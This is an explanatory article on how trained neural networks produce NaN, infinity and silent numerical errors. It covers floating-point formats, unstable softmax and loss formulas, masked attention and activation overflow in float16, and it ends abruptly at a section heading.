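# NaN and numerical-error failures in trained neural networks

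## What is a NaN, and how can a neural network compute one?

NaN, short for "Not a Number", is a special value in computer arithmetic that represents the result of an operation with no defined answer, such as 0 divided by 0. A neural network can produce a NaN because it performs a long sequence of multiplications, additions and a few other functions on numbers that the computer stores with limited size and precision. A trained network may give sensible answers on every test its developers ran and then return NaN for one unusual input. For much the same reason, it may also return a number that looks normal but is wrong.

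### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit s, an exponent e and a fraction f (many authors call the fraction the mantissa). Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.f

where the bias is a constant that lets the exponent go below zero. The number 6.5, for example, is 1.625 × 2². The exponent bits set the range of a format, meaning how large and how small its numbers can get. The fraction bits set its precision, meaning how close together those numbers lie.

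Three formats matter most here, although newer hardware also offers 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The ranges below come from *Half Precision Arithmetic* (Higham, 2018), and the spacing is calculated from the number of fraction bits.

| | float32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 1, 8, 23 | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Largest value | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |
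| Smallest normal value | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Spacing just above 1 | 0.00000012 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |

Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits. Float16 has finer steps between numbers, but its largest finite value is 65,504. Bfloat16, which Google designed for neural networks, keeps the range of float32 but has very coarse steps, which double in size at every power of 2. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) gives the example of three consecutive bfloat16 numbers: 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048. The format can't represent numbers between these, such as 65,800.

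*ZipServ* (2026) calls bfloat16 the de facto standard for running large language models. *ZipCCL* (2026) reports that it is also the most common format for training them, with float32 kept for a few steps that are sensitive to rounding error, such as adding up many small corrections to the weights.

### Infinity, zero and NaN

Nearly all processors follow IEEE 754, a standard from 1985 that specifies what to do when a result does not fit its number format. If the result is too large, it overflows, and the processor normally stores infinity. In float16, 300 × 300 gives +∞ because 90,000 is too large for the format. If a nonzero result is too small, it underflows, and the processor stores a "subnormal" number, which has fewer significant digits, or zero if the result is too small even for a subnormal. In float16, 0.001 × 0.001 gives a result about 1% too large, and 0.0001 × 0.0001 gives exactly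 zero.

According to *Hawkeye* (2026), infinity and NaN are both encoded with exponent bits that are all ones. The value is infinity if the fraction is zero and a NaN otherwise.

Infinity does not have to cause trouble. Dividing 3 by infinity gives 0, which is a reasonable answer, and dividing 3 by 0 gives infinity. The trouble comes from operations where no single answer is reasonable. Two quantities that both grow without limit can have any ratio at all, so there is nothing sensible to return for ∞/∞. The operations that create a NaN where there was none before include:

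- ∞ − ∞
- 0 × ∞
- 0/0 and ∞/∞
- the square root of a negative number
- the logarithm of a negative number

William Kahan, the standard's chief designer, covered these cases in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754* (1997). The standard he described prescribes a NaN for all of them except the logarithm, for which well-written software also returns a NaN.

Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. NaN + 1 and 0 × NaN are both NaN, so multiplying a NaN by a weight of zero does not remove it. The few operations that return an ordinary number are mainly those whose result would be the same whatever number replaced the NaN.

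The second rule is that every ordered comparison with a NaN is false. If x is NaN, then x < 5 and x ≥ 5 are both false. Even x = x is false, which gives programmers a quick test for NaN. The rule can also make a safety check fail. Rejecting readings above 100 is the same as accepting only readings of at most 100 when the readings are ordinary numbers, but the first check lets a NaN through and the second stops it.

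### Why the computation continues

Processors now carry on after computing 0/0, but earlier machines often stopped. Kahan mentions the CDC 6600 of 1963, which had an "Indefinite" value that interrupted the program as soon as any operation used it, and says this is why nobody used such values.

The IEEE 754 number system includes infinity and NaN, which makes it closed, meaning that every arithmetic operation produces a value in the system (Higham, 2020, *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic?*). The next step of a computation therefore always has a value to use.

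Kahan defends this design on the grounds that the program is better placed than the processor to decide how to handle an exceptional event. For example, a program searching for the point where a function equals zero may try a guess where the function is undefined. Halting there would end the search needlessly, but if the processor returns NaN, the program can try another guess. The processor also sets a flag whenever an invalid operation creates a NaN. The flag stays set until the program clears it, so the program can check once at a convenient point instead of checking every step.

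This works only if somebody checks the flags, and Kahan complained that most programming languages gave no easy access to them. He was also less confident about overflow than about NaN, writing that in matrix computations an infinite result is almost always worthless and "soon turns into NaN or, worse, misleading numbers". This matters for neural networks because they consist largely of matrix computations.

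### Networks, training and inference

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. A popular one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks also normalise: they subtract the mean of the values from each value and divide by the standard deviation. In a classifier or a language model, the last layer produces logits, one raw score for each class or each token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

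softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax can produce a NaN from finite logits in two ways. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) gives the example of logits 10, 100 and 1,000 in float32. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026, but the other two overflow, so the sum is infinite. The first class gets 22,026/∞, which is 0, and the other two get ∞/∞, which is NaN. If all the logits are −1,000 or lower, every exponential underflows to zero and the division becomes 0/0. The usual fix is to subtract the largest logit from all of them first, which doesn't change the result mathematically but prevents both the overflow and the zero sum. This doesn't help if a logit is already ∞, because the subtraction is then ∞ − ∞.

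A network runs in two settings, training and inference. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error with a loss function and adjusts the weights to reduce it. To do so, it computes gradients, which measure how changing each weight affects the loss. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the network processes inputs from its users.

A NaN in training tends to be permanent. Kloberdanz and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with the naive softmax above. After a couple of passes through the data, the probability of one class underflowed to zero. The next step divided by that probability and produced a NaN in the gradient, which then spread to the weights and every later output. The loss also became NaN, so a developer who looked at it would have known something was wrong, but the software kept training. Training in float16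 usually includes an automatic check as well. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how standard software multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from underflowing, and lowers the factor as soon as it finds an infinite gradient.

During inference, unlike training, there is no loss to monitor and the weights do not change, so a NaN disappears along with the input that caused it. The next input may well get a normal answer. Unless someone kept the output, there is no record of the failure.

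### One bad value in a three-layer network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how a NaN spreads. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and stores every value in float16. Its weights are larger than real ones usually are, to keep the arithmetic short.

- Layer 1 computes a = 100x₁ + 100x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, then applies ReLU.
- Layer 2 computes 0.5a + b and −0.5a + b, then normalises the pair to give u and v.
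- Layer 3 computes three logits, 2u + 0v, 0u + v and u + v, then applies softmax.

| Step | Input (2, 1) | Input (400, 300) in float16 | Input (400, 300), exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 300, 1 | ∞, 100 | 70,000, 100 |
| Layer 2, before normalising | 151, −149 | ∞, −∞ | 35,100, −34,900 |
| Mean of the pair | 1 | NaN | 100 |
| Layer 2, normalised | 1, −1 | NaN, NaN | 1, −1 |
| Logits | 2, −1, 0 | NaN, NaN, NaN | 2, −1, 0 |
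| Probabilities | 0.844, 0.042, 0.114 | NaN, NaN, NaN | 0.844, 0.042, 0.114 |

With the input (400, 300), the two products in layer 1 are 40,000 and 30,000. Each fits in float16, but their sum does not, so a becomes infinite. Layer 2 multiplies a by a positive weight and by a negative weight, producing infinities of opposite sign. The first NaN appears when the normalisation adds these infinities to compute their mean. Subtracting that mean from each value makes both values NaN. The logits in layer 3 are therefore NaN too. The first logit gives v a weight of zero, but 0 × NaN is NaN, and u is also NaN.

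The last column is frustrating because in exact arithmetic this input gets the same ordinary prediction as (2, 1). The computation failed only because one intermediate value was about 7% too large for its format.

Bfloat16 would have avoided the NaN but still introduced rounding errors. It stores 70,000 as 70,144. In layer 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 256 apart, so adding 100 changes nothing and b is silently lost. The final probabilities are still correct, but only because the normalisation would have removed b anyway.

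### Defects, failures and silent errors

The float16 network would have had a fault even if nobody had ever given it the input (400, 300). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define this kind of fault in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*. They treat a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix products or logarithms. Each operation has an invalid range, the set of operand values for which it returns NaN or infinity. For the logarithm, this is everything below the smallest positive number in the format. A node has a *numerical defect* if some valid input, together with some valid weights, can bring its operands into the invalid range.

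Whether a network has a defect depends on which inputs and weights count as valid. For the image classifier ResNet-50, Li and colleagues take valid inputs to be pixel values between 0 and 1 and valid weights to lie between −1 and 1. In the toy network with the weights given, if both inputs lie between 0 and 10, layer 1 never exceeds 2,000 and its sum has no defect. If inputs can reach 400, the sum has a defect. Because the definition also covers all valid weights, a defect belongs to the design of a network, and every model trained from that design inherits it. Some of those models may still have weights for which no valid input causes a numerical error.

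A *numerical failure* occurs when a defective operation returns a non-finite value (a NaN or an infinity) for a particular input. A defect can therefore remain in a deployed model for years without causing a failure.

A *silent numerical error* is a finite output that is wrong because of limited range or precision. In *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, Siegert (2026) rounded real atmospheric data to float16 and bfloat16. In float16, every sea-level pressure value, roughly 100,000 pascals, overflowed. In bfloat16, every value stayed finite, but the typical error was 148 pascals, enough to lose meaningful information about the weather. A check for NaN and infinity would catch the overflow but miss the rounding error. Siegert solved this by keeping the physical data in float32 and running only the network in 16 bits.

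A numerical failure inside a network can also end as a silent error, where the output is wrong but contains no infinity or NaN. Suppose a float16 program computes x/(x² + 1) for x = 300. The square overflows to infinity, and 300 divided by infinity is 0. The correct answer is about 0.0033.

Silent errors affect current language models too. Qi and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. One program generates the answers and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights but round differently, and in bfloat16 this gave noticeably different probabilities for the same text. Qi and colleagues blame this mismatch for much of the instability of such training, and switching to float16, which has finer steps, greatly reduced the mismatch. Yet the choice of format had little effect on one small model's score on a set of competition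 mathematics problems, which was 50.4% in bfloat16, 50.6% in float16 and 51.5% in float32.

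## Which loss functions and operations produce NaNs?

The loss function is one of the easiest places to produce a NaN. Cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers and language models, takes the logarithm of a probability, and in limited precision a probability can come out as exactly zero. Suppose softmax gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the labels y₁ to yₙ are 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. The cross-entropy is

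loss = −(y₁ log p₁ + … + yₙ log pₙ)

In exact arithmetic, every term of the cross-entropy loss except the correct class's is zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of that class's predicted probability. The loss is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as that probability shrinks.

### Cross-entropy in float32

If a two-class classifier outputs the float32 logits 0 and 110 for an input that belongs to class 2, its prediction is excellent. The exact probability of class 1 and the exact loss are both about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

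In a softmax that follows the formula literally, exp(110) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁴⁷ overflows to infinity. The probability of class 2 is then ∞/∞, and the loss is NaN.

The usual fix, subtracting the largest logit, turns the logits into −110 and 0, so nothing overflows. But exp(−110) is smaller than the smallest positive float32 number, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so it underflows to zero. The probabilities are now exactly 0 and 1, which is as close to the truth as float32 allows. The loss is still

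−(0 × log 0 + 1 × log 1) = −(0 × (−∞) + 0) = NaN

So the program fails on an input that the network classified correctly with near certainty. A gap of about 104 between two logits is enough to cause the failure, and gaps tend to widen as training succeeds.

A program can avoid multiplying zero by infinity by looking up only the logarithm for the correct class. That gives the right loss in this example, but if class 1 had been correct, the computed loss would be −log 0, which is infinite, when the true loss is 110.

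A better solution is never to compute the probability at all. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Let m be the largest logit. Each exp(zⱼ) equals exp(m) × exp(zⱼ − m), so exp(m) comes out of the sum as a common factor, and its logarithm is just m:

log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) = m + log(exp(z₁ − m) + … + exp(zₙ − m))

This is the log-sum-exp identity. Substituting it gives

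log pᵢ = (zᵢ − m) − log(exp(z₁ − m) + … + exp(zₙ − m))

One term in the remaining sum is exp(0) = 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 1 and n and its logarithm is finite. Some terms may still underflow, but they are too small to affect the sum.

| | Softmax as written | Largest logit subtracted | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | 1, ∞ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Probabilities | 0, NaN | 0, 1 | not needed |
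| Log probabilities | −∞, NaN | −∞, 0 | −110, 0 |
| Loss if class 2 is correct | NaN | NaN | 0 |
| Loss if class 1 is correct | NaN | ∞ | 110 |

The order of the subtractions matters too. Kloberdanz and colleagues recommend subtracting m from zᵢ first, rather than adding m to the logarithm and subtracting the total. For example, if two logits both equal 10,000,000, where neighbouring float32 numbers are 1 apart, the exact log probability is −log 2, or −0.693. Adding m to log 2 gives 10,000,000.693, which rounds to 10,000,001, and subtracting that from the logit gives −1. Subtracting m first gives −0.693.

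The neural network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow have built-in losses that take logits and do all this internally. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) point out in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that programmers sometimes apply softmax themselves and then pass the result to a loss that applies it again. Nothing overflows, but with two classes the second softmax turns probabilities of 0 and 1 into 0.27 and 0.73, so the loss can never fall below 0.31, however good the network is.

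### Why adding a small constant can fail

A programmer who discovers a log 0 will often write log(p + ε) instead, where ε is a small number such as 10⁻¹⁰. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation*, describe a TensorFlow program in which this didn't work. The network reconstructs its input, and a sigmoid function squashes each output x̂ into the range from 0 to 1. For a true value x, the loss is

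−(x log(x̂ + 10⁻¹⁰) + (1 − x) log(10⁻¹⁰ + 1 − x̂))

The logarithm of x̂ + 10⁻¹⁰ is safe in float32, because at x̂ = 0 it is about −23. The other logarithm fails when x̂ is 1:

1. The program adds 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. The nearest float32 numbers are 1 and about 1.00000012, so the sum rounds to 1 and the constant is gone. (Python may do this addition in 64 bits, where the constant survives, but the sum still rounds to 1 when TensorFlow converts it to float32.)
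2. Subtracting x̂ gives 1 − 1 = 0.
3. The logarithm of 0 is −∞.
4. The program multiplies this by 1 − x. If x is also 1, the product is 0 × (−∞), which is NaN. For any smaller x, the loss is infinite.

Yan and colleagues instead say the failure occurs because the computer represents 1 as a number between 1 + 10⁻⁸ and 1 + 10⁻⁷, so the subtraction gives a negative number, whose logarithm is NaN. This can't be right for float32, which stores 1 exactly and has no numbers in that interval. The subtraction could give a negative result only if the sigmoid returned slightly more than 1. But they are right that the fix fails. GRIST, their tool for finding inputs that cause NaNs, triggered this bug in all ten attempts, whereas ten runs on the program's own data did not trigger it.

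Writing (1 − x̂) + 10⁻¹⁰ solves the problem because the program then adds the constant to 0 rather than 1. Kloberdanz and colleagues list a similar repair, in which developers moved the constant to the end of a sum.

The required size of the constant depends on the number format. In bfloat16, 1 + ε rounds back to 1 for any ε up to 0.0039. In float16, 10⁻¹⁰ is too small to store and becomes zero, so adding it to p in log(p + 10⁻¹⁰) gives no protection. A fix tested in float32 can therefore stop working after the model is converted to 16 bits.

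Even when the constant ε is not rounded to zero, the loss and gradient can still be wrong. With the earlier logits of 0 and 110, the network is confidently wrong if class 1 is correct. Setting ε = 10⁻¹⁰ gives a loss of 23 instead of 110. The derivative of the softmax contains the factor p₁, which is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the network learns nothing from this mistake. In the log-sum-exp form, the derivative with respect to each logit is pᵢ − yᵢ. This is −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 2, which pushes both logits in the right direction.

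Developers also guard operations by clipping, which forces a value into a safe range. Li and colleagues located the developers' fixes for 13 numerical defects and found that 12 restricted the range of some value, explicitly or implicitly. Clipping prevents the NaN but can produce a silent numerical error. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. To avoid dividing by zero, PyTorch 2.2.1 raised any length below 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸. For a vector of length 9.2 × 10⁻⁹, this gave a similarity of 0.84 instead of 0.91. The program used the similarity to calculate the cost of moving resources between two places, and got 0.160 instead of 0.090.

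### Infinite derivatives

Some operations return a perfectly good value and still ruin training, because their derivative is infinite at that point. Yan and colleagues found an example on the PyTorch forum. A user had written a version of batch normalisation, a layer that normalises values over a group of examples. To prevent division by zero, the user added a constant to the denominator:

output = (x − μ) / (√σ² + ε)

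Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance. Training ran for a while and then produced NaNs anyway.

If all the values in the group are equal, the variance is zero and the output is correctly 0/ε = 0, but the gradient is NaN. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which is infinite at v = 0. The chain rule multiplies it by the derivatives of the neighbouring steps, which contain the factor x − μ. That factor is zero, and 0 × ∞ gives NaN.

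The standard formula for batch normalisation puts the constant ε inside the square root, as √(σ² + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁵, the derivative of this square root with respect to σ² is about 158 at zero variance. Because the derivative is finite, multiplying it by zero gives zero rather than NaN.

### Vulnerable operations

The table below combines the operations that Yan and colleagues consider most likely to fail with two from Li and colleagues, powers and averages.

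| Operation | Valid range | Result outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| y / x | x ≠ 0 | infinity, or NaN if y is also 0 |
| exp(x) and exp(x) − 1 | x below about 88.7 in float32, 11.1 in float16 | infinity |
| log(x) | x > 0 | −∞ at 0, NaN below |
| log(1 + x) | x > −1 | −∞ at −1, NaN below |
| √x | x ≥ 0 | NaN |
| x to a negative power | x ≠ 0 | infinity |
| log of the absolute gamma function | x is not 0, −1, −2, … | infinity |
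| Average of n values | n > 0 | NaN |
| Derivative of √x | x > 0 | infinity at 0, NaN below |
| Derivative of arccos(x) | −1 < x < 1 | −∞ at −1 and 1, NaN beyond |

These ranges slightly understate the risk, because dividing by a nonzero number close to zero can also overflow. In float32, 1/x is infinite for positive x below about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. For this reason, Li and colleagues also count the smallest positive number in the format as an invalid divisor.

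Rounding can also push a value slightly outside its mathematically possible range. For example, cosine similarity should lie between −1 and 1, but Kloberdanz and colleagues found that an old PyTorch implementation returned 1.0000002 for two nearly identical vectors. This happened because it multiplied by the reciprocal of a square root instead of dividing by the square root directly. The error is harmless in most programs, but taking the arccosine of the result to get the angle between the vectors produces a NaN.

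For more complicated functions, nobody may know the valid range. Sharmin and colleagues compiled a database of 61 numerically unstable functions, 56 of them from earlier work, and tried to identify by hand which inputs make each one fail, but succeeded for only 11. Matrix inversion, for instance, fails when the matrix is close to having no inverse, which is hard to express as a check on the individual entries.

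### Ordinary inputs that reach the invalid ranges

Ordinary inputs can reach these ranges. Many image and audio programs normalise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation before passing it to the network. If a camera's lens cap is on and every pixel has the same value, the standard deviation is zero and every pixel becomes 0/0, which is NaN. Yan and colleagues report that deep-speaker, a speaker-recognition program, normalised frames this way and was released before anyone noticed the bug.

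A constant image can also produce a silent error. If rounding makes the computed mean differ slightly from the pixel value, every pixel has the same tiny deviation from the mean, and the standard deviation is equal in size. Dividing the deviation by the standard deviation sets every pixel to 1 or every pixel to −1, so the network receives values that come only from rounding error.

Another ordinary case is the average of an empty set, which is 0/0. In language-model training, programs often leave some tokens out of the loss, such as padding or the user's half of a conversation, and average over the rest. If a long conversation is cut off before the model's first reply, no tokens remain to average. Li and colleagues include a loss averaged over zero items in their list of invalid ranges.

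Attention can produce NaNs when every position in a sequence is masked. Attention is the operation that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. For each token, it computes a score for every position in the sequence, applies softmax to the scores and uses the resulting weights to average the information at those positions. To make it ignore a position, such as padding, the program adds −∞ to that position's score, which gives a weight of exp(−∞) = 0. This works as long as at least one position remains unmasked. If the program masks them all, every score is −∞, and when softmax subtracts the largest score from each one, it computes −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN.

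PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)*, the description of a change to the library's code, reports that its developers considered weighting all the masked positions equally in this case but chose to return NaN, partly because it was easier to implement. They reasoned that users could discard the rows containing NaNs. Discarding a row removes the NaNs from the output but not from the gradients, because the discarded row receives a gradient of zero, and zero times NaN is NaN. A reply in the forum thread *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values* explains that one such row can turn the whole gradient of the values, the quantities that attention averages, into NaN.

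A common workaround replaces −∞ with a large negative number. With −1,000,000 in all four positions, softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, so the output is finite but averages information that the model was supposed to ignore. The averaging doesn't matter if the program then discards the row. In float16, however, −1,000,000 is too large in magnitude to store and becomes −∞ again.

PyTorch's developers eventually changed the attention function to return zeros for fully masked rows. To save time, the new code runs the ordinary softmax and replaces any NaN with zero, without checking whether the row is fully masked. If a score overflows to +∞ for an unrelated reason, the resulting NaNs also become zeros, which hides a failure that used to be easy to detect. The developer who wrote the change acknowledged this and sketched a stricter version that zeroes a row only if its largest score is −∞, but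 said it would be slower.

The change applies to PyTorch's attention function but not to its general softmax function. PyTorch's current documentation for *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* still includes a short program presented as equivalent to it, but that program uses the ordinary softmax. A developer who copies the program will get NaNs for fully masked rows.

### The DeepStability database

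To find out which parts of deep-learning software have numerical problems, Kloberdanz and colleagues searched the commits (recorded code changes) of PyTorch and TensorFlow for keywords such as "overflow", "NaN" and "stable". The search found 189 commits in PyTorch and 696 in TensorFlow. Many of the TensorFlow commits were about stable software releases rather than numerical stability, so they narrowed that search to 307. Two of the researchers analysed the commits independently and excluded 6 that they could not agree on or were unsure about. This left 123 relevant commits from PyTorch and 129 from TensorFlow, which make up the DeepStability database. Of these 252 commits, 187 are repairs and 38 are tests.

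Loss functions account for 10 of the 252 commits, or 4%. Basic mathematical operations, such as sums, logarithms and variances, account for 38, statistical distributions for 26, and data processing, which includes batch normalisation, for 22. Activation functions, which include softmax, account for 13.

The database doesn't show that loss functions are safe, because it covers only the libraries, whose built-in losses many experts have examined, and not the programs that people write with them. The naive cross-entropy and the failed constants above come from users' programs. Yan and colleagues' benchmark does cover such programs, with 79 numerical bugs in 63 of them. But they found many of these programs by searching GitHub for operations they had already listed, so their sample can't show how often each operation fails in practice either.

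Kloberdanz and colleagues also classified the errors:

| Type of error | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow only | 118 | 46.8% |
| Loss of precision only | 86 | 34.1% |
| Overflow and underflow | 19 | 7.5% |
| Underflow only | 16 | 6.3% |
| Other combinations, invalid input or no error | 13 | 5.2% |

Overflow seems to be the most common problem, but some of these cases involve integers, which have no infinity or NaN. In one, a counter overflowed on text files of more than two billion words. In another, a binary search computed the midpoint of two positions as (L + R)/2, and L + R overflowed. After finding PyTorch's fix for this bug, Kloberdanz and colleagues found the same bug in TensorFlow and submitted a fix, which the developers accepted. According to Li and colleagues, numerical defects make up just over 60% of the database.

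The most common solution was to rewrite a formula (63 commits), for example into log-sum-exp form. The next most common were using a larger number type (59), switching to a different algorithm (43) and limiting the range of inputs (21). Worryingly, 14 commits loosened an accuracy test and 12 ignored a failing test or error message.

### When a defect in the loss matters after training

A plain classifier never runs its loss in deployment because it has no label to compare its prediction with. It returns the probabilities or the class with the largest logit. A defect in its cross-entropy can ruin training, but if training ends with finite weights, the defect can't affect any later prediction.

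Research on numerical defects sometimes blurs the distinction between failures in training and failures in inference. Li and colleagues say that they focus on inference failures. In their main example, they find weights and an input that make a small classifier produce the logits 100.9 and −100.9. Softmax turns these into exactly 1 and 0, and the program fails when it takes the logarithm of 0. But that logarithm is part of the training loss, which also needs the correct label as input. A deployed copy of the classifier would return 1 and 0 without any NaN.

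They also argue that an input that causes an invalid derivative in training will also cause a failure in inference. The batch normalisation example contradicts this because √0 is 0, so the output is finite.

Some programs use a trained language model to choose between answers by adding up the log probabilities of the tokens in each one. If the program computes each probability before taking its log, and a single token's probability underflows to zero, the answer scores −∞. Two such answers tie, and subtracting their scores gives NaN. If the program instead computed the log probabilities directly with log-sum-exp, the answers might score −110 and −150, and it could still rank them.

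Library functions for log probabilities can also fail. Kloberdanz and colleagues describe one for the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of a given number of successes in repeated trials. For a logit of 90.5, meaning that success is almost certain, the function returned −∞ instead of 0. The cause was probably overflow in the exponential of the logit, which is about 2 × 10³⁹ and exceeds the float32 limit. Kloberdanz and colleagues instead attribute the overflow to multiplying the logit by the number of trials, but that product would be far below the limit for any realistic number of trials.

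The loss matters again whenever training resumes. Companies fine-tune deployed models on new data, and other people run published training programs on their own data. Yan and colleagues warn that a bug that never appeared on the original data may appear then. A model that used to work can then stop working for every input.

The 0 × log 0 problem also occurs in reinforcement learning. Many methods add an entropy term, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ), to reward the model for spreading probability across several actions. In a game, a program may rule out illegal moves by setting their logits to −∞. The probability of an illegal move is then 0 and its logarithm is −∞, so their product is NaN. Log-sum-exp doesn't help because the logarithm really is infinite, so the program has to leave illegal moves out of the sum.

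Defects in the layers and preprocessing steps that run during inference are more dangerous for a deployed model. Whether a normalisation layer is at risk can depend on where it gets its statistics. Standard batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current group of examples during training, but Ben Braiek and Khomh explain that it switches to averages stored from training when the network is in use, so a constant image can't then make its divisor zero. The frame normalisation in deep-speaker always computes the standard deviation from the frame itself, so it is just as vulnerable after training.

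Fully masked sequences have also caused NaNs in attention during inference. In ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running trained networks, one attention routine divided 1 by a sum of zero when a sequence contained only padding, producing a NaN. A commit shown on SemanticDiff, a code review website, fixes the bug by writing zeros for such sequences, as PyTorch's attention function does.

A numerical error in a layer can also change a prediction without producing a NaN. Sharmin and colleagues tested 15 real-world applications from GitHub with a tool that generates inputs to trigger numerical errors, and found 13 previously unknown bugs. In one case study, TumorScope, a model trained on brain MRI images, predicted "no tumor" after a numerical error inside the program, when the correct output was "tumor".

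## When do a trained network's own activations overflow?

A network with correct code and well-trained weights can still fail when it runs in a different number format from the one used in training. Activations are the values a network computes for a particular input. An activation of 100,000 is harmless in bfloat16 or float32 but becomes infinity in float16.

People still use float16 because it takes half the memory of float32 and has finer steps than bfloat16. Some hardware also leaves little choice. Siegert notes that Nvidia's processors have had fast float16 arithmetic since 2017 but fast bfloat16 only since 2020, and the Neural Engine in Apple's chips works natively in float16.

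### From one infinity to a NaN

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this list. Before a layer uses the list, it normalises a copy, often with RMSNorm, which divides every value by the root mean square of the list:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

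(RMSNorm also multiplies each result by a learned weight, which doesn't matter here.) Suppose one token's list contains 60,000, 300 and −200, and a layer adds 8,000 to the first value. In float16:

1. The sum is 68,000, which overflows to ∞.
2. The next RMSNorm computes a root mean square of ∞.
3. It divides each value by ∞. The results for 300 and −200 are zero, but ∞/∞ is NaN.
4. The next matrix multiplication combines the NaN with the token's other values, so they all become NaN.
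5. Attention compares later tokens with this one. One NaN score makes the sum in softmax NaN, so the later tokens become NaN too.

If the overflow happens at the first token, the model's whole output is NaN. Layer normalisation, an older method, reaches NaN even sooner because it first subtracts the mean, which means computing ∞ − ∞.

This failure can also occur without producing a NaN. For example, the values 300, 20 and −10 all fit in float16, but if a program computes RMSNorm entirely in that format, 300² overflows. The root mean square is then infinite, so all three outputs are zero instead of 1.73, 0.12 and −0.06. Squaring overflows for activations with a magnitude of about 256 or more, so this can happen far below the float16 limit.

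Standard software for language models avoids the squaring problem. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the machine instructions of the main kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor) and found that the softmax and RMSNorm kernels convert their inputs to float32 before computing anything. The conversion doesn't help if an earlier kernel has already stored an infinity, and hand-written or automatically converted code may skip it.

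On some hardware, even the first kind of failure is silent. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), Apple's engine never produces a NaN. It returns zero for undefined operations such as ∞/∞ and treats an incoming NaN as +∞. A sigmoid that receives a NaN therefore returns 1.0, which looks like a confident answer, and checking the output for NaNs won't reveal the error.

### How large activations get

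Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 versions of openly available models on the same 5,000 texts to find out how close current models come to the limit (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*). The texts included web pages, code, mathematics and several languages, and averaged about 3,900 tokens. For each model, the researchers recorded the largest absolute value in the residual stream and in the outputs of its main components.

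| Model | Largest activation | Multiple of float16's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | at least 245,760 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | at least 157,696 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | at least 43,008 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | 0.47 |
| Ling-mini (20 trillion training tokens) | 10,240 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.002 |
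| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 0.002 |

The figures marked "at least" come from one representative layer, so another layer may have a higher peak.

The peaks differ by a factor of more than 5,000, and model size predicts them poorly. Within a family, larger models usually have higher peaks, but the differences between families are much greater. Newer models don't have consistently higher or lower peaks. Peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 but fell sharply in Qwen3.5, and they also rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. In Ling-mini, the peak rose by a third as training went from 5 trillion to 20 trillion tokens.

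Chen and colleagues also report lower peaks in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Qwen3-30B-A3B's peak was 1/23 that of the ordinary Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's was 1/14 that of Qwen3.5-27B. These are only two pairs from one family, and the models in each pair may have been trained differently. Another mixture-of-experts model in the survey, gpt-oss-20b, has one of the highest peaks outside the Gemma family.

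The peaks don't seem to come from a few unusual texts. The researchers repeated the measurement for four models on random samples of 1,000 and 2,000 texts, and the peaks stayed at the same order of magnitude, with a standard deviation of at most about 10% of the mean. But none of the texts was longer than 4,096 tokens, and rarer inputs could still produce higher peaks.

### Massive activations

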